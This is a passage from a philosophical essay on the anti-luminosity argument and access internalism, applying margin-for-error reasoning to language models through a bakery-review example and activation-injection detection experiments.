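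The fallback seems to give Mr Davis less than he needs. The question all morning was whether he feels cold, and "cold" covers many different feelings. Srinivasan points out that someone might be able to hear that French and German sound different without being in a position to know which is French. Similarly, even if Mr Davis cannot be wrong in thinking "I feel like this", he could still be unsure whether feeling like this is feeling cold.

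Weatherson considers it an open question for science and philosophy whether any of us has states like Mr Davis's, and thinks that if we do, there aren't many of them. Williamson says that we have no cognitive home, while Weatherson thinks we may have "just a small apartment with some afternoon sun". It is not absurd that feeling cold might include the belief that one feels cold, but it is quite implausible that knowing where to buy the best Guinness includes the belief that one knows it. Weatherson therefore accepts Williamson's conclusion about knowing that one knows.

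### Does confidence-safety ask too much?

A constitutive link between feeling and belief does not block the version of the argument that uses degrees of confidence, so Berker argues that knowledge does not require confidence-safety.

Berker imagines measuring how cold someone feels in units he calls freezons. She is at 50 freezons at dawn and −50 at noon, and her confidence that she feels cold falls linearly with the feeling, from 1 to 0. If *f* is her feeling in freezons and *c* is her confidence, then *f* = 100*c* − 50. She believes that she feels cold when her confidence is above 0.8, and she feels cold when she is above 30 freezons. By the formula, she drops to both thresholds at the same moment. Confidence-safety implies that just before that moment, her belief is too unreliable to be knowledge. Berker calls this "daft", because her beliefs about whether she feels cold look as reliable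 as beliefs could be.

Srinivasan answers with the example of Henry, who watches glasses fill with water. His confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the fraction of it that is full, and he believes that it is at least half full when his confidence reaches 50%. His beliefs are therefore never wrong, but he is not a perfect judge of glasses. When a glass is only a fifth full, clearly less than half, he is still 20% confident that it is at least half full, and when it is four-fifths full, he is only 80% confident.

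Berker's subject has the same defect. At 20 freezons she is well short of feeling cold, yet she is 70% confident that she feels cold. Her confidence matches how cold she feels, but an ideal judge of whether she feels cold would have confidence that matches whether she does.

Srinivasan then considers a harder case for her own view. Henrietta watches full glasses drain. Her confidence that a glass is at least half empty stays near zero until the glass is almost half empty, climbs steeply to 80% at the halfway point, and reaches 100% soon afterwards. She counts as believing it once her confidence reaches 80%, so she believes that a glass is at least half empty exactly when it is. Unlike Henry, she is a very good judge. But when a glass is 49% empty, she is already 79% confident that it is at least half empty, which is false.

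Srinivasan thinks Henrietta doesn't know that the glass is at least half empty at the moment this becomes true, because a moment earlier, when the claim was still false, she was almost ready to act on it.

Berker replies to this kind of answer by considering a subject much like Henrietta, whose confidence is high until just before the boundary and then drops steeply but smoothly. He argues that such a person must sometimes be reliable enough to know right up to the boundary, because otherwise knowledge would require perfection. He compares her to a warning light that turns red when a room gets hotter than a set temperature. No real light changes colour in an instant, but we would still call a well-made one reliable and be right to rely on it the whole time.

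This shows that the light is good enough for the people who use it, who rarely care about a hundredth of a degree. It is less clear that someone who watched it redden could know the room was above the mark when it was only a hundredth of a degree above. Luminosity requires knowledge even then. Srinivasan also denies that confidence-safety demands perfection, since the principle rules out knowledge only close to the boundary. Even Henry knows that a glass is at least half full when it is nearly full to the brim, and most of us do far better than Henry.

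Intuitions about Henrietta's final moment aren't strong enough to settle the matter alone. But luminosity may fail even if Berker is right about confidence-safety. In *Losing confidence in luminosity*, Goldstein and Waxman (2020) reject confidence-safety and still argue against luminosity. They define a person's confidence in a claim as the chance that she relies on it across nearby cases. An ideally reliable person relies on it in exactly the nearby cases where it is true, so her confidence equals the share of nearby cases where it is true.

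Suppose we measure coldness from 0 to 1, and a person feels cold above 0.7. Suppose also that nearby cases are those within 0.1 of her actual coldness, all equally likely, and that knowledge requires confidence above 70%. At 0.71 she feels cold, but the nearby cases run from 0.61 to 0.81, and she feels cold in only 55% of them. Her ideal confidence is therefore 55%, which is too low for knowledge. It doesn't pass 70% until her coldness passes 0.74, so between 0.7 and 0.74 even an ideally reliable person feels cold without knowing it.

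This argument relies on an unusual account of confidence, though not on a safety principle. At 0.71 the person feels cold but is not confident enough to believe it. Someone who accepts the constitutive link in both directions will say this is impossible for an attentive person and conclude that Goldstein and Waxman have the wrong ideal.

Barz, by contrast, accepts confidence-safety in *Luminosity Guaranteed*, but argues that a constitutive link still guarantees luminosity if we think about our feelings using what David Chalmers calls direct phenomenal concepts. These concepts are partly made up of the feelings they stand for, rather like the feeling that fills the blank in Mr Davis's thought. A slightly warmer feeling would then presumably produce a slightly different thought, so high confidence a moment later need not be misplaced confidence in the same thought. Anyone who defends luminosity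 this way would still have to explain how a person gets from "I feel like this" to "I feel cold".

### A creature that would be luminous

Srinivasan admits that some possible creatures escape the argument. Suppose Henrietta's confidence that the glass was at least half empty jumped from zero to 80% at the exact point where this became true, instead of climbing gradually. She would have had no confidence in the claim a moment earlier, so there would be no nearby case of misplaced confidence. The condition that the glass is at least half empty would then be luminous for her, even though it is about the glass and not her mind.

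A woman on the cold morning could become gradually less sure on either side of the boundary, provided that her confidence fell sharply at the boundary itself, both in her case and in every very similar one. That sharp fall would not have to take her all the way from certainty to no confidence at all.

Berker suggests that a constitutive link might produce such a pattern in us. The link would have to connect how cold a person feels with how confident she is that she feels cold, not merely the feeling with the belief. He thinks Williamson isn't entitled to assume there is no such link. He also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between patterns of confidence that are reliable enough for knowledge and patterns that aren't, let alone show that human patterns are never reliable enough.

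Srinivasan replies that the critics have lost track of the question, which is whether human mental states are luminous. Imaginary creatures are a fair test of confidence-safety, because a principle about knowledge should hold for any creature that knows things, but they don't help show that feeling cold is luminous for human beings. If the mere possibility of a luminous creature were enough to defeat the anti-luminosity argument, the argument would have been hopeless from the start. Whether we are luminous depends on how our confidence actually behaves. Answering that requires psychology for people and experiments on models' reports for language models.

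### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

A sharp jump is hard to believe in for a slowly fading chill, but it may be more plausible for one's own beliefs. *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (2025) argues that Williamson's case is much weaker for beliefs. A condition is "bright" if, whenever it holds, the subject is in a position to believe that it holds. Since knowing something involves believing it, every luminous condition is bright, but a bright condition might not be luminous.

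Williamson used the example of Mr Magoo's tree to argue against the idea that whoever knows something knows that they know it. The example does not show that belief isn't luminous. If we replace "knows" with "believes" throughout the argument, Magoo ends up believing that the tree is not 666 inches tall. The tree is 666 inches tall, so his belief is false. But a false belief is not a contradiction, as false knowledge would be, so we have no reason to give up the assumption that when Magoo believes something, he believes that he believes it.

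The cold morning example is a more serious threat. The woman starts out believing that she feels cold and ends up not believing it, and we can ask whether she always knows that she has this belief. We now have to consider both her confidence that she feels cold and her confidence that she *believes* she feels cold. The paper offers two accounts of how these might be related, and Goldstein and Waxman had discussed similar versions of both.

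On the all-or-nothing account, a person is certain that she believes a claim if her confidence in it is at or above some threshold, say 70%, and has no confidence at all that she believes it if her confidence in the claim is lower. As the woman warms up, her confidence that she feels cold falls gradually, but when it passes 70%, her confidence that she believes she feels cold drops from 100% to zero. This contradicts the graded disposition premise, which requires a possible case where her attitude to feeling cold is the same as it is a millisecond after the boundary, and her confidence that she has the belief is at most slightly lower than it was before the boundary. There can't be such a case if the all-or-nothing account is necessarily true of her. She is then like the Henrietta whose confidence jumps, and she can satisfy confidence-safety and know that she has the belief for as long as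 she has it.

On the matching account, a person's confidence that she believes a claim always equals her confidence in the claim. If she is 70% confident that she feels cold, she is 70% confident that she believes it. Both kinds of confidence fall slowly, so a defender of the account can accept the graded disposition premise and dispute confidence-safety instead. The usual reason for requiring safety is that we cannot reliably tell very similar cases apart. According to *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, that reason no longer applies if our confidence about our beliefs follows our beliefs exactly. The paper compares us to a device that displays whatever a thermometer reads. When the thermometer goes up a degree, the old display would be wrong, but the device already shows the new reading.

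The comparison doesn't seem to fit. Once the device shows 21 degrees, it has no leftover confidence in 20, so it doesn't violate confidence-safety. On the matching account, the woman does have leftover confidence, which is the same problem Henry has. Just below the threshold, she is almost 70% confident that she believes she feels cold, although she doesn't believe it. Even when her confidence that she feels cold falls to 20% and she plainly doesn't believe it, she is still 20% confident that she does.

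The all-or-nothing account is therefore the better hope, if it is true of us. One reason to think it is comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who observed that we find out whether we believe something by considering the world instead of looking inwards. Asked whether I believe there will be a third world war, I consider whether there will be one. If my answer is yes, I can report straight away that I believe it. This procedure turns a graded opinion into a plain yes or no, which is roughly what the all-or-nothing account needs. But it does not follow that the answer switches from yes to no at exactly the same level of confidence in all similar cases.

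The paper also describes someone at a window in Oxford who watches a distant figure in a suit walk closer until it suddenly strikes her that this is Timothy Williamson. Her confidence that it is him jumps at that moment, and it is natural to think that she knows at once that she has formed the belief. But this is not a gradual series, and nobody disputes that a sudden change can be easy to notice. The hard case for the all-or-nothing account is one where her confidence in the claim changes gradually but her confidence that she believes it has to jump.

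Some experimental evidence also comes from studies of metacognition (people's monitoring of their own thinking), in which volunteers classify what they see and then rate how likely they are to be right. They tend to be more confident when they are right. *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* treats this as indirect and defeasible support for both accounts. The support looks weaker than that, because the ratings measure a volunteer's confidence that her answer was right, and what matters here is her certainty that it was her answer. She can have the second without the first. A general tendency also could not show that people know their beliefs all the way up to the boundary between having a belief and lacking it.

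Still, this is probably the most promising place to look for luminosity, because it is easier to see how making up our minds could settle what we think we believe than whether we feel cold.

### What a self-belief is based on

The replies so far are attempts to rule out false belief, or misplaced confidence, in the cases near the boundary. Johnson (2021), in *Disjunctive luminosity*, allows it. The woman may still believe that she feels cold just after she has stopped, and the later situation may even seem the same to her as the earlier one. Johnson argues that she can nevertheless know that she feels cold right up until she stops.

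The reply depends on what a belief is based on. If I see that it is raining, I know that it is, even if I could easily have believed a false report that it was raining. A sensible safety requirement therefore counts only nearby mistakes with the same basis. Usually the basis of a belief is a method, such as looking, inferring or taking someone's word. But Johnson, drawing on work with Dorit Bar-On, holds that we use no method to learn that we are in pain. If someone asks why I think I am in pain, the natural answer is that I just am. The pain itself is my reason for the belief.

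On Johnson's account, a true belief that one feels cold is based on feeling cold, which can't be the basis of a false one because the feeling is absent. Since a false belief never shares its basis with a true one, it can't make the true one unsafe. In the cold morning case, this blocks the use of belief-safety, because the nearby false belief no longer counts against the true one. The account doesn't challenge the disposition premise.

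We might worry that the same argument would make a true belief about a real barn safe however many fakes stand nearby, since that belief is based on the barn. Johnson answers that our eyes come between us and the barn, and fakes can fool them, whereas nothing comes between us and our feelings. When we are wrong about how we feel, the cause is some confusion or malfunction in ourselves.

That is plausible for the dental patient who takes the vibration of a drill for pain. It is much less plausible for the woman at half past eight on the cold morning. Her feeling in the next millisecond is almost exactly the same and would produce the belief in almost the same way, so we don't need to suppose that anything has gone wrong with her. Williamson's requirement covers beliefs on *similar* bases as well as identical ones, and the two feelings look about as similar as two bases can be. Johnson has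 to say that they differ in kind because one is a feeling of cold and the other isn't. Srinivasan regards appeals to a difference in basis as an easy reply but not a convincing one.

Other defenders focus on mental acts rather than states. Larrauri Pertierra (2024), in *Luminosity and Dispositions to Believe*, notes that Soteriou and Jenkins take judgments to be luminous. On this view, a person can't judge that it will rain, or deliberate about whether to take an umbrella, without knowing that she is doing so, because that knowledge is part of the act.

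The view that knowing you are in a mental state is part of being in it has some appeal for judging. If making a judgment is a sudden act, it may not fade, and then the anti-luminosity argument lacks the gradual series of cases it needs. Deliberating does seem to fade. Someone thinking about whether to move house can drift by small degrees into a daydream about gardens. If she knows that she is deliberating for as long as she does it, then she knows it in the last case of deliberation, right before a case in which she isn't deliberating. This is incompatible with the margin-for-error premise, so a defender who makes knowledge part of deliberation still has to explain why the premise is false.

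### The price of luminosity

A defender of luminosity who accepts that knowledge must be safe will usually have to deny the disposition premise, in its plain or graded form, and say that the woman's inclination to think she feels cold vanishes within a millisecond. Larrauri Pertierra argues that this position distorts what dispositions are. If a disposition to believe always vanishes at the same moment as the belief, then it is either nothing more than the belief or unrelated to it. Either way, safety becomes too easy to achieve, because a belief could count as safe merely by stopping in time, whatever the person was inclined to think.

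A believer in the constitutive link can answer that feelings are a special case, and that dispositions about them need not behave like dispositions about marbles in a jar. But this leads to the other way out, which is to treat self-knowledge as unlike other knowledge. Some philosophers already hold that our ability to know how we feel follows from our concepts rather than from any power of detection, and so self-knowledge is "no cognitive achievement". If feeling cold were the same thing as believing, on reflection, that one feels cold, the belief would have nothing to track, and the stories about glasses and barns would be irrelevant.

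Srinivasan accepts that this position is consistent but thinks it gives up more than it preserves. Williamson holds that all knowledge worth the name is an achievement of some kind. A defender who exempts self-knowledge from the reliability requirement can still say "she always knows that she feels cold", but "knows" no longer means what it means in "she knows that it is raining".

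## Whether justification can require access if nothing is luminous

The view that nothing is luminous threatens access internalism, which requires that whenever something justifies someone in believing a claim, she is in a position to know, by reflection alone, that it does.

Bradley (2026), in *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, distinguishes access internalism from mentalism, which says only that whatever justifies a belief is an internal mental state. A mentalist can accept that people sometimes can't tell which states they are in, but an access internalist can't accept this about states that justify beliefs. Some internalists also require access to the absence of justification. Smithies (2012), in *Moore's Paradox and the Accessibility of Justification*, holds that someone who has justification to believe a claim also has justification to believe that she has it, and that someone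 who lacks it has justification to believe that she lacks it.

The usual motive for requiring access is fairness. If a computer fed a brain in a vat experiences exactly like ours, nearly all the brain's beliefs about its surroundings would be false, and its ways of forming them would be unreliable. Yet it seems wrong to blame the brain, because it has no way to find out. A related thought is that rules for forming beliefs should be usable. As the philosopher Jim Pryor explains the internalist's demand, someone following a rule that requires a belief in certain circumstances must be able to tell whether she is in them.

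### Support that fades

Suppose a language model has to say whether a bakery opens on Sundays. A search tool retrieves a page of 1,000 customer reviews. Of these, 990 mention buying something there on a Sunday and ten complain that it was shut. The model answers yes because the page supports that answer to degree *s*.

Smithies treats support as the probability of a claim given the evidence. Byrne (2021) notes in *Smithies's Mentalism and E=K* that, on this view, evidence can justify a belief without making it certain. For simplicity, let *s* be the share of reviews that mention a Sunday purchase, and suppose the page justifies the answer when *s* is at least 0.9.

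Now replace the favourable reviews with complaints, one at a time, until only 500 favourable ones are left. In each case the model does all it can, by reflection, to settle whether the page is good enough to justify its answer. It judges by overall impression. A model that counted the reviews would get the number exactly right, like someone timing a candle with accurate instruments, but most evidence doesn't come in units that anyone can count. The following claims can't all be true:

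1. Access: if the page justifies the answer, the model is in a position to know that it does.
2. Effort: if the model is in a position to know this, it knows it.
3. Margin for error: if the model knows in one case that the page justifies the answer, the page also justifies it in the next case.
4. With 990 favourable reviews, the page justifies the answer.
5. With 500, it doesn't.

As in the cold morning example, the first three claims lead step by step from the true premise that the page is good enough at 990 to the false conclusion that it is good enough at 500. At 900, the page justifies the answer, but with one review fewer it would not. If claim 3 is true, the model can't know at 900 that the page is good enough, so the access requirement is false.

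Claim 3 depends on the disposition premise, which says that a model that treats 900 favourable reviews as enough must be somewhat disposed to treat 899 as enough. We can assume for now that real models meet this condition. A defender could also appeal to a constitutive link between being justified and believing that one is, but it is hard to see how the model's opinion could help settle what share of the reviews is favourable.

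The same problem arises if an access internalist replies that 900 reviews aren't enough for a model that can't know they are enough. Suppose the model's impressions have a margin of 30 reviews, so that it can know there are at least 900 only when there are at least 930. If we make 930 the new minimum, the model can know that the page meets it only when there are at least 960. Raising the minimum to 960 means there must be at least 990, and raising it to 990 means there must be at least 1,020, which is more reviews than the page contains.

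Another possible reply is to ask for justified belief instead of knowledge. Berker calls a condition "lustrous" if anyone in it is always in a position to justifiably believe that they are in it. Justified belief, unlike knowledge, apparently doesn't have to be safe from error. For example, Berker could justifiably believe that his book was on his desk at home even if a burglar had just taken it. So perhaps the model can justifiably believe at 900 that the page is good enough, even if its belief at 899 would be justified but false.

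Smithies argues in *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency* that this doesn't help anyone who wants access in both directions. At 899 the page isn't good enough, so the model would have to be in a position to justifiably believe that it isn't. If it could also justifiably believe that the page is good enough, it would have justification for a contradiction. So a justified belief that the page is good enough can't be false.

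Smithies adds that a justified belief must be sensitive to whatever justifies it, which here is the fact that the page is good enough. At 899 the page is no longer good enough, but the model is almost as confident as it was at 900. Its belief at 900 is therefore not sensitive enough to count as justified, so justified belief needs a margin for error too.

Access in one direction survives this argument. But it allows the model at 899 to be justified in believing that it is permitted to answer when it is not, so it is poor guidance.

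### The externalist's answer

Externalists deny that justification has to be accessible. A reliabilist, for example, says a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can tell. Internalists have often objected that people can violate such a requirement without knowing it. Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*, replies that if nothing is luminous, people can violate any requirement without knowing it, so the objection applies to internalism too.

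She imagines Fred, who knows that he ought to give to the more effective of two charities. He researches them thoroughly, but his evidence is misleading and he chooses the wrong one. He has done what he ought not to do, but we don't blame him. Fred could still blamelessly do wrong if we said instead that he ought to give to whichever charity his evidence favours, because he can't always know which one that is. The model is in Fred's position if it answers yes with 899 favourable reviews.

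A rule can still be useful when we don't always know what it requires. Srinivasan gives the example of setting the table for Passover with one more place than there will be guests. That rule guides people well, even though a guest may fail to turn up. If internalists accept that such a rule can guide us, they must accept that externalist rules can too. If they insist that a rule guides us only when we always know what it requires, then internalist rules don't guide us either.

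An internalist can respond by asking for less. For the page of reviews, there are three requirements to consider, in decreasing order of what they require of the model itself:

- **Always knowable:** whenever the page justifies the answer, the model is in a position to know that it does.
- **Knowable away from the boundary:** whenever the page justifies the answer with enough to spare, the model is in a position to know that it does.
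- **Knowable by an idealised subject:** whenever the page justifies the answer, a version of the model with the same page and perfect judgment would know that it does.

If the disposition premise is true of a subject, the anti-luminosity argument rules out the requirement that the subject's justification always be knowable. The model could meet this requirement only if its confidence that the page is good enough dropped sharply between 900 and 899, however the reviews were worded or ordered. It would also have to draw equally sharp distinctions in every other kind of evidence it relied on.

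### Access away from the boundary

With 990 favourable reviews, losing a few would make no difference, so the argument gives no reason to think that the model can't know the page is good enough. It is hard to say how far from the boundary is far enough, and Merlo considers three proposals.

John Hawthorne proposes that we can know a condition holds whenever it determinately holds. This might help with vague conditions. But a page with exactly 900 favourable reviews determinately has at least 900, so when the boundary is exact, the proposal is no weaker than the requirement the anti-luminosity argument refutes.

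Earl Conee's proposal covers only exemplary cases. Perhaps 990 reviews would be an exemplary case of good support but 950 wouldn't. If the model can also know that the page is good enough at 950, Conee has conceded more than he needed to.

Keith DeRose suggests that we can know a condition holds when it isn't even close to failing. Merlo asks what "close" means. If it means within a fixed distance of failing, such as 30 reviews, then one model might know the condition holds within that distance while another might not know it even well outside. If it means close enough to threaten knowledge, the proposal amounts to little more than the claim that safe confidence is knowledge.

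For a developer, a fixed distance is still the most useful of these because she can test it. She could show a model pages with different numbers of favourable reviews and see how far from 900 its judgments become reliable. The anti-luminosity argument permits knowledge away from the boundary but doesn't guarantee it, so a model that is bad at weighing evidence might go wrong even at 990.

Merlo's own, more flexible proposal is that in every case we can know we are in some condition specific enough to answer any ordinary question about our minds. This condition can differ from case to case, and he gives up on finding one that we can detect whenever it holds. He compares this to owning a weather station that measures wind speed precisely but not perfectly. The owner never knows the exact speed, but no aspect of the weather is hidden from her. In the same way, a person who can't know that she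 feels cold may still know that she feels barely cold. Merlo offers this as a position that defenders of privileged access could take, but doesn't argue that it is true.

"Barely cold" has to mean something like "near the border between cold and not cold". If it meant "cold, but only just", someone who knew that she felt barely cold could conclude that she felt cold, which she supposedly can't know. For the model at 900, the equivalent is knowing that its support is between 0.87 and 0.93.

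The model could also avoid error about its own justification by being cautious, as Merlo thinks people can about their own minds. When there are at least 930 favourable reviews, it could answer that the page is good enough. When there are fewer than 870, it could answer that the page isn't, and otherwise that it can't tell.

Whether this gives internalists what they wanted depends on whether justification only permits an answer or requires one. If it only permits an answer, caution works well, because a model that answers only when it is sure that it may will hardly ever answer without justification, though it will sometimes withhold an answer it was entitled to give. If justification requires an answer, caution doesn't help, because a model that stays silent at 900 has violated the requirement and can't know that it has. Smithies seems committed to the stricter view, since he assumes that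 for any claim, we have justification for exactly one of believing it, disbelieving it and withholding belief.

Merlo suggests that we could change the requirement so that what someone should believe depends only on facts about her mind that she can know. Bradley develops a version of this idea while accepting the anti-luminosity argument in full. He says that no single substantive rule can always guide us, but in every situation some rule or other can. He joins these rules into one long "Uber-norm", which specifies what to do given the strongest evidence a person has access to. Under this norm, the model should answer yes if the most it knows about the page is that *s* is at least 0.9, and should say that the page leaves the matter unclear if the most it knows is that *s* is between 0.87 and 0.93.

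One objection is that the model may not know which part of the rule applies. At 930 it knows that *s* is at least 0.9, but it isn't in a position to know that it knows this. Bradley replies that it doesn't have to. *Accessibilism Defined* (2016) distinguishes the things a person has access to from the facts about which things those are. On Bradley's view, justification depends on those facts, but the person needs access only to the things themselves. The model could follow the Uber-norm by responding reliably to what it knows, just as people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar.

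This is a reasonable account of following a rule, but it makes the case against externalism much weaker, because people also respond dependably to many facts about the world around them. Bradley answers that access depends on how well a state is integrated with the rest of the system, especially the parts that control behaviour. He describes someone who can say only that a pointer is between 52 and 54 but reaches straight for 53. On this view, a model's access to a state would depend on whether the state drives its answers, whether or not the model could report it. Bradley is not convinced that justification requires access, and agrees that his reasoning may suit mentalism better.

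Schoenfield (2015), in *Internalism without Luminosity*, gives a further reason to doubt that partial access favours internalism. We can usually know what our experiences are like, but also whether there is a table in front of us in good light. So being usually knowable doesn't distinguish our experiences from our surroundings. Our surroundings may even be easier to know, as Eric Schwitzgebel argues from psychological evidence.

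Schoenfield therefore defends a modest internalism that doesn't rely on access. Paul Revere plans to light one lantern if the British come by land and two if they come by sea. If the British use decoys, he will in practice respond to how they *appear* to be coming. His friends should take that into account, even if he never reflects on how things appear to him. Similarly, a model told to say yes if the bakery opens on Sundays will respond to what it concludes from the retrieved page. Its internal states matter because the world affects its answer through them, and they would matter just as much if it had no access to them.

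### Access for an idealised subject

Smithies wants to keep access in every case, including those at the boundary, so he distinguishes two senses of being in a position to know. Someone is in an "epistemic position" to know a claim if she meets all the epistemic conditions for knowing it, including having justification to believe it. She is in a "doxastic position" to know it if she is also able to turn that justification into knowledge.

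Someone can have justification for a belief without basing the belief on it. Byrne imagines a student who knows that Smithies's first name is Declan but can't recall it when they meet. She believes that it starts with D, but only because a prankster told her that his philosophy department hires only people whose first names do. Her knowledge of his name supports this belief, but she doesn't hold it for that reason. Similarly, a model might have 990 favourable reviews in its context but answer yes because of a guess it picked up in training.

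Limited powers of discrimination can have a similar effect. Suppose someone is looking at the shade red-48. She can tell it from red-49 when she sees them side by side, but not when she sees one after the other. Smithies thinks her experience gives her justification to believe that she is experiencing red-48. But she can't form a justified belief that she is, because she could easily have believed the same while experiencing red-49.

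Smithies applies this distinction to the cold morning, and it works the same way for the bakery. The anti-luminosity argument needs a series in which neighbouring cases are close. The model treats 900 and 899 as nearly the same, so in one sense they are close. But Smithies counts cases as epistemically close only if the evidence in them gives similar justification for the same claims. At 900, the model has justification to believe that the page is good enough, and at 899 it has justification to believe that it isn't. The two cases are therefore not close in his sense, even if the model can't detect the difference.

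One review in a thousand could reverse what the model has justification to believe about the page, surprising as that may seem. A perfect judge of the page would correctly say yes at 900 and no at 899. The model's limits affect what it can do with its justification, but Smithies denies that they affect what justification it has.

The drawback is that an epistemic position may be one that nobody could use. Byrne points out that, in the ordinary sense, someone who could know a thing only by drastically improving her conceptual powers isn't in a position to know it. In that sense, the model at 900 isn't in a position to know that the page is good enough. Smithies can accept this, because he grants for the sake of argument that nothing is luminous in the doxastic sense.

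An externalist will ask what is left of the original motive for requiring access. An ideal that the model can't reach gives it no guidance in borderline cases. Falling short of the ideal isn't always blameworthy either, since Smithies accepts that limited capacities can excuse a failure to believe what one has justification to believe. He thinks ideals are still worth having, in epistemology as in morality or chess. By ordinary standards, the logician Gottlob Frege was justified in believing an axiom that Bertrand Russell later showed to lead to paradox. The belief would not have survived ideal reflection, but Smithies thinks Frege came close enough to the ideal to meet those ordinary standards.

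The idealised requirement also has a use unrelated to guidance or blame. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Smithies's later argument that it is never rational to believe something while believing that one lacks justification for it. If access could fail even for an ideal subject, the evidence might support both "the bakery opens on Sundays" and "I have no justification to believe the bakery opens on Sundays", and it would be hard to explain why believing both would be wrong.

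Idealising can go too far. If a subject's limits don't matter, perhaps a brain in a vat is in an epistemic position to know that it is in a vat, and the model is in an epistemic position to know that someone forged the reviews. Smithies replies that there would then be no justified false beliefs. If we were always in an epistemic position to know when we weren't in an epistemic position to know something, anyone with a false belief would be in an epistemic position to know that it wasn't knowledge, which would undermine their justification for it. But a model that answers yes because of skilfully forged reviews seems justified, although it is wrong. So the ideal subject should judge the evidence on the page perfectly but have no other information.

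This requirement survives the anti-luminosity argument, but it tests theories of justification more than it tests models. The requirement is that whatever determines whether the page is good enough must be available in the model's evidence. The number of favourable reviews meets it, because anyone who could count would find that number there, but the reliability of the training that taught the model to read reviews does not, because reflecting on the page could never reveal it. A model could satisfy the requirement and still be unable to report anything about its own evidence.

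## Whether a model can be put through a gradual series

The bakery example assumed the disposition premise, but Srinivasan defends that premise only for creatures like us. Language models differ from us in ways that might matter here. They calculate with numbers that have a smallest step, developers can make them answer yes or no, and the same input can lead to exactly the same calculation twice. So someone could accept Williamson's argument about people and still think it fails for models.

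The argument applies to a model if one of its internal states can change in small steps and the model tends to judge neighbouring cases alike. Researchers can arrange these steps.

### Turning up an injected concept

Suppose we add the direction for "London" to a model's activations at strength 2, then 1.99, then 1.98 and so on down to 0, and ask each time whether the model detects an injected thought. These 201 cases form a gradual series for the condition "carries an injection of strength 1 or more", which holds down to 1.00 and fails from 0.99 onward.

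Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, took much larger steps, but their results show roughly what to expect. They trained seven models to report injections, including Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 42 layers. They made each concept's vector much as Rubin and colleagues did, by subtracting the average for 152 everyday words, and added it at layer 28. But they didn't rescale the vector, so strength 1 is the difference itself, and their strengths aren't comparable with those of Rubin and colleagues.

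After training on 500 concepts, Gemma was tested on 121 new ones. It detected 0% of the injections at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2, and it gave no false alarms in the main test. Models without this training do far worse. Gemma missed the injections at strength 0.5 even though its training had included injections at that strength and rewarded it for reporting them.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa expected a steep rise, because the best possible detector would depend on a signal-to-noise ratio:

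SNR = *α*√(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*)

*α* is the strength of the injection and *v* is the concept's vector. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the activations at that point in the network ordinarily vary from prompt to prompt, and which of them vary together. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to directions with little ordinary variation, where an injection stands out more. *v*ᵀ is *v* written as a row, so *v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v* is a single number. The detector reduces the activations to one score, and the SNR is the distance between its average scores with and without the injection, measured in standard deviations.

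Suppose the detector flags an injection when its score passes a threshold, and we allow false alarms in 1% of clean trials. If the scores are normally distributed, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the average clean score. An injection with an SNR of 1 raises the average score by one standard deviation, which is 1.33 short of the threshold, so the detector catches about 9% of such injections. At an SNR of 2.33, the average score is at the threshold, and the detector catches 50%. At an SNR of 4, it catches about 95%. Since the SNR is proportional to *α*, making an injection four times as strong can raise the detection rate from about 9% to about 95%.

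The formula predicts the steepness better than it predicts Gemma's actual rates. A single curve of this kind through 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2 would give 29% detection at strength 0.5 and false alarms in about a tenth of clean trials, but both of Gemma's rates were zero. One possible reason is that the rates pool many concepts with vectors of different lengths, so some concepts become detectable at lower strengths than others.

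Researchers could also build a gradual series by turning the vector while keeping its length fixed. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used the cosine to compare vectors made by different methods. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Gemma detected 89% of vectors with a cosine of 0.80 to the kind it had trained on, 64% at 0.70 and 1% at 0.29.

### A reading that is slightly off

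A simpler example shows why a system can miss cases near a boundary. Suppose an activation can take any value from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01, and the condition is that the value is at least 5. The condition holds for 501 of the 1,001 possible values. The part of the model that produces the report relies on an internal reading that can be up to 0.2 above or below the activation's actual value.

If the model said yes whenever the reading was at least 5, it would sometimes say yes when the activation was 4.9. A cut-off of 5.2 prevents every false yes, because an activation of 4.99 can't produce a reading above 5.19. But an activation of 5.3 may produce a reading of 5.1, and then the model won't say yes even though the condition holds. The model is certain to say yes only when the activation is at least 5.4, because the lowest possible reading is then 5.2. So in the 40 cases from 5.00 to 5.39,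 the model might not say yes.

Halving the error to 0.1 halves the gap, leaving 20 such cases. If there is no error, the cut-off can go back to 5 and the gap disappears.

*Intransitivity and Vagueness* (Halpern 2018) gives a general result for a subject whose estimate of some quantity can be off by up to *e*. To avoid falsely reporting that the quantity has reached a threshold, the subject must report only when its estimate is at least *e* above that threshold. Since the estimate can also be *e* too low, the subject is certain to report only when the quantity itself is at least 2*e* above the threshold.

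Halpern's example is a robot that tastes coffee with a sweetness sensor. The sensor works in units of ten grains of sugar, so a perfect one would read 0 for 0–9 grains, 1 for 10–19 and 2 for 20–29. The real sensor can respond as if the cup held up to four grains more or fewer than it does. It can therefore read 2 for a cup with 16 grains, as if the cup held 20, but not for a cup with 15, because four more grains would make only 19.

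Halpern uses this to object to Williamson. In an argument much like the one about Mr Magoo's tree, Williamson assumes that someone looking at a crowd of exactly *n* people does not know that there aren't exactly *n* − 1. The robot is a counterexample to the same assumption about grains of sugar. If it understands its sensor and gets a reading of 2 from a cup with 16 grains, it knows that there aren't 15. It also knows that there are at least 16, although this is a boundary case, so the margin-for-error premise is false of the robot.

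This is a good objection to the premise, but it doesn't make the condition "at least 16 grains" luminous for the robot. The same cup could have given a reading of 1, which is compatible with anything from 6 to 23 grains. The robot is guaranteed a reading of at least 2 only if there are 24 or more grains. This leaves a gap of eight cases, from 16 to 23 grains, which is again twice the error. In these cases, the robot knows that there are at least 16 grains only if it happens to get a high reading.

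Halpern's objection is also weaker against the version of the argument that uses confidence. The robot's readings go straight from 1 to 2, so its confidence can rise sharply between them. In the activation example, the readings change by small amounts. An activation of 5.00 may give a reading of 5.20, and the model correctly answers yes, but an activation of 4.99 may give a reading of 5.19. If the model's confidence follows its reading, it is nearly as confident at 4.99, where it is wrong. By confidence-safety, it therefore doesn't know at 5.00.

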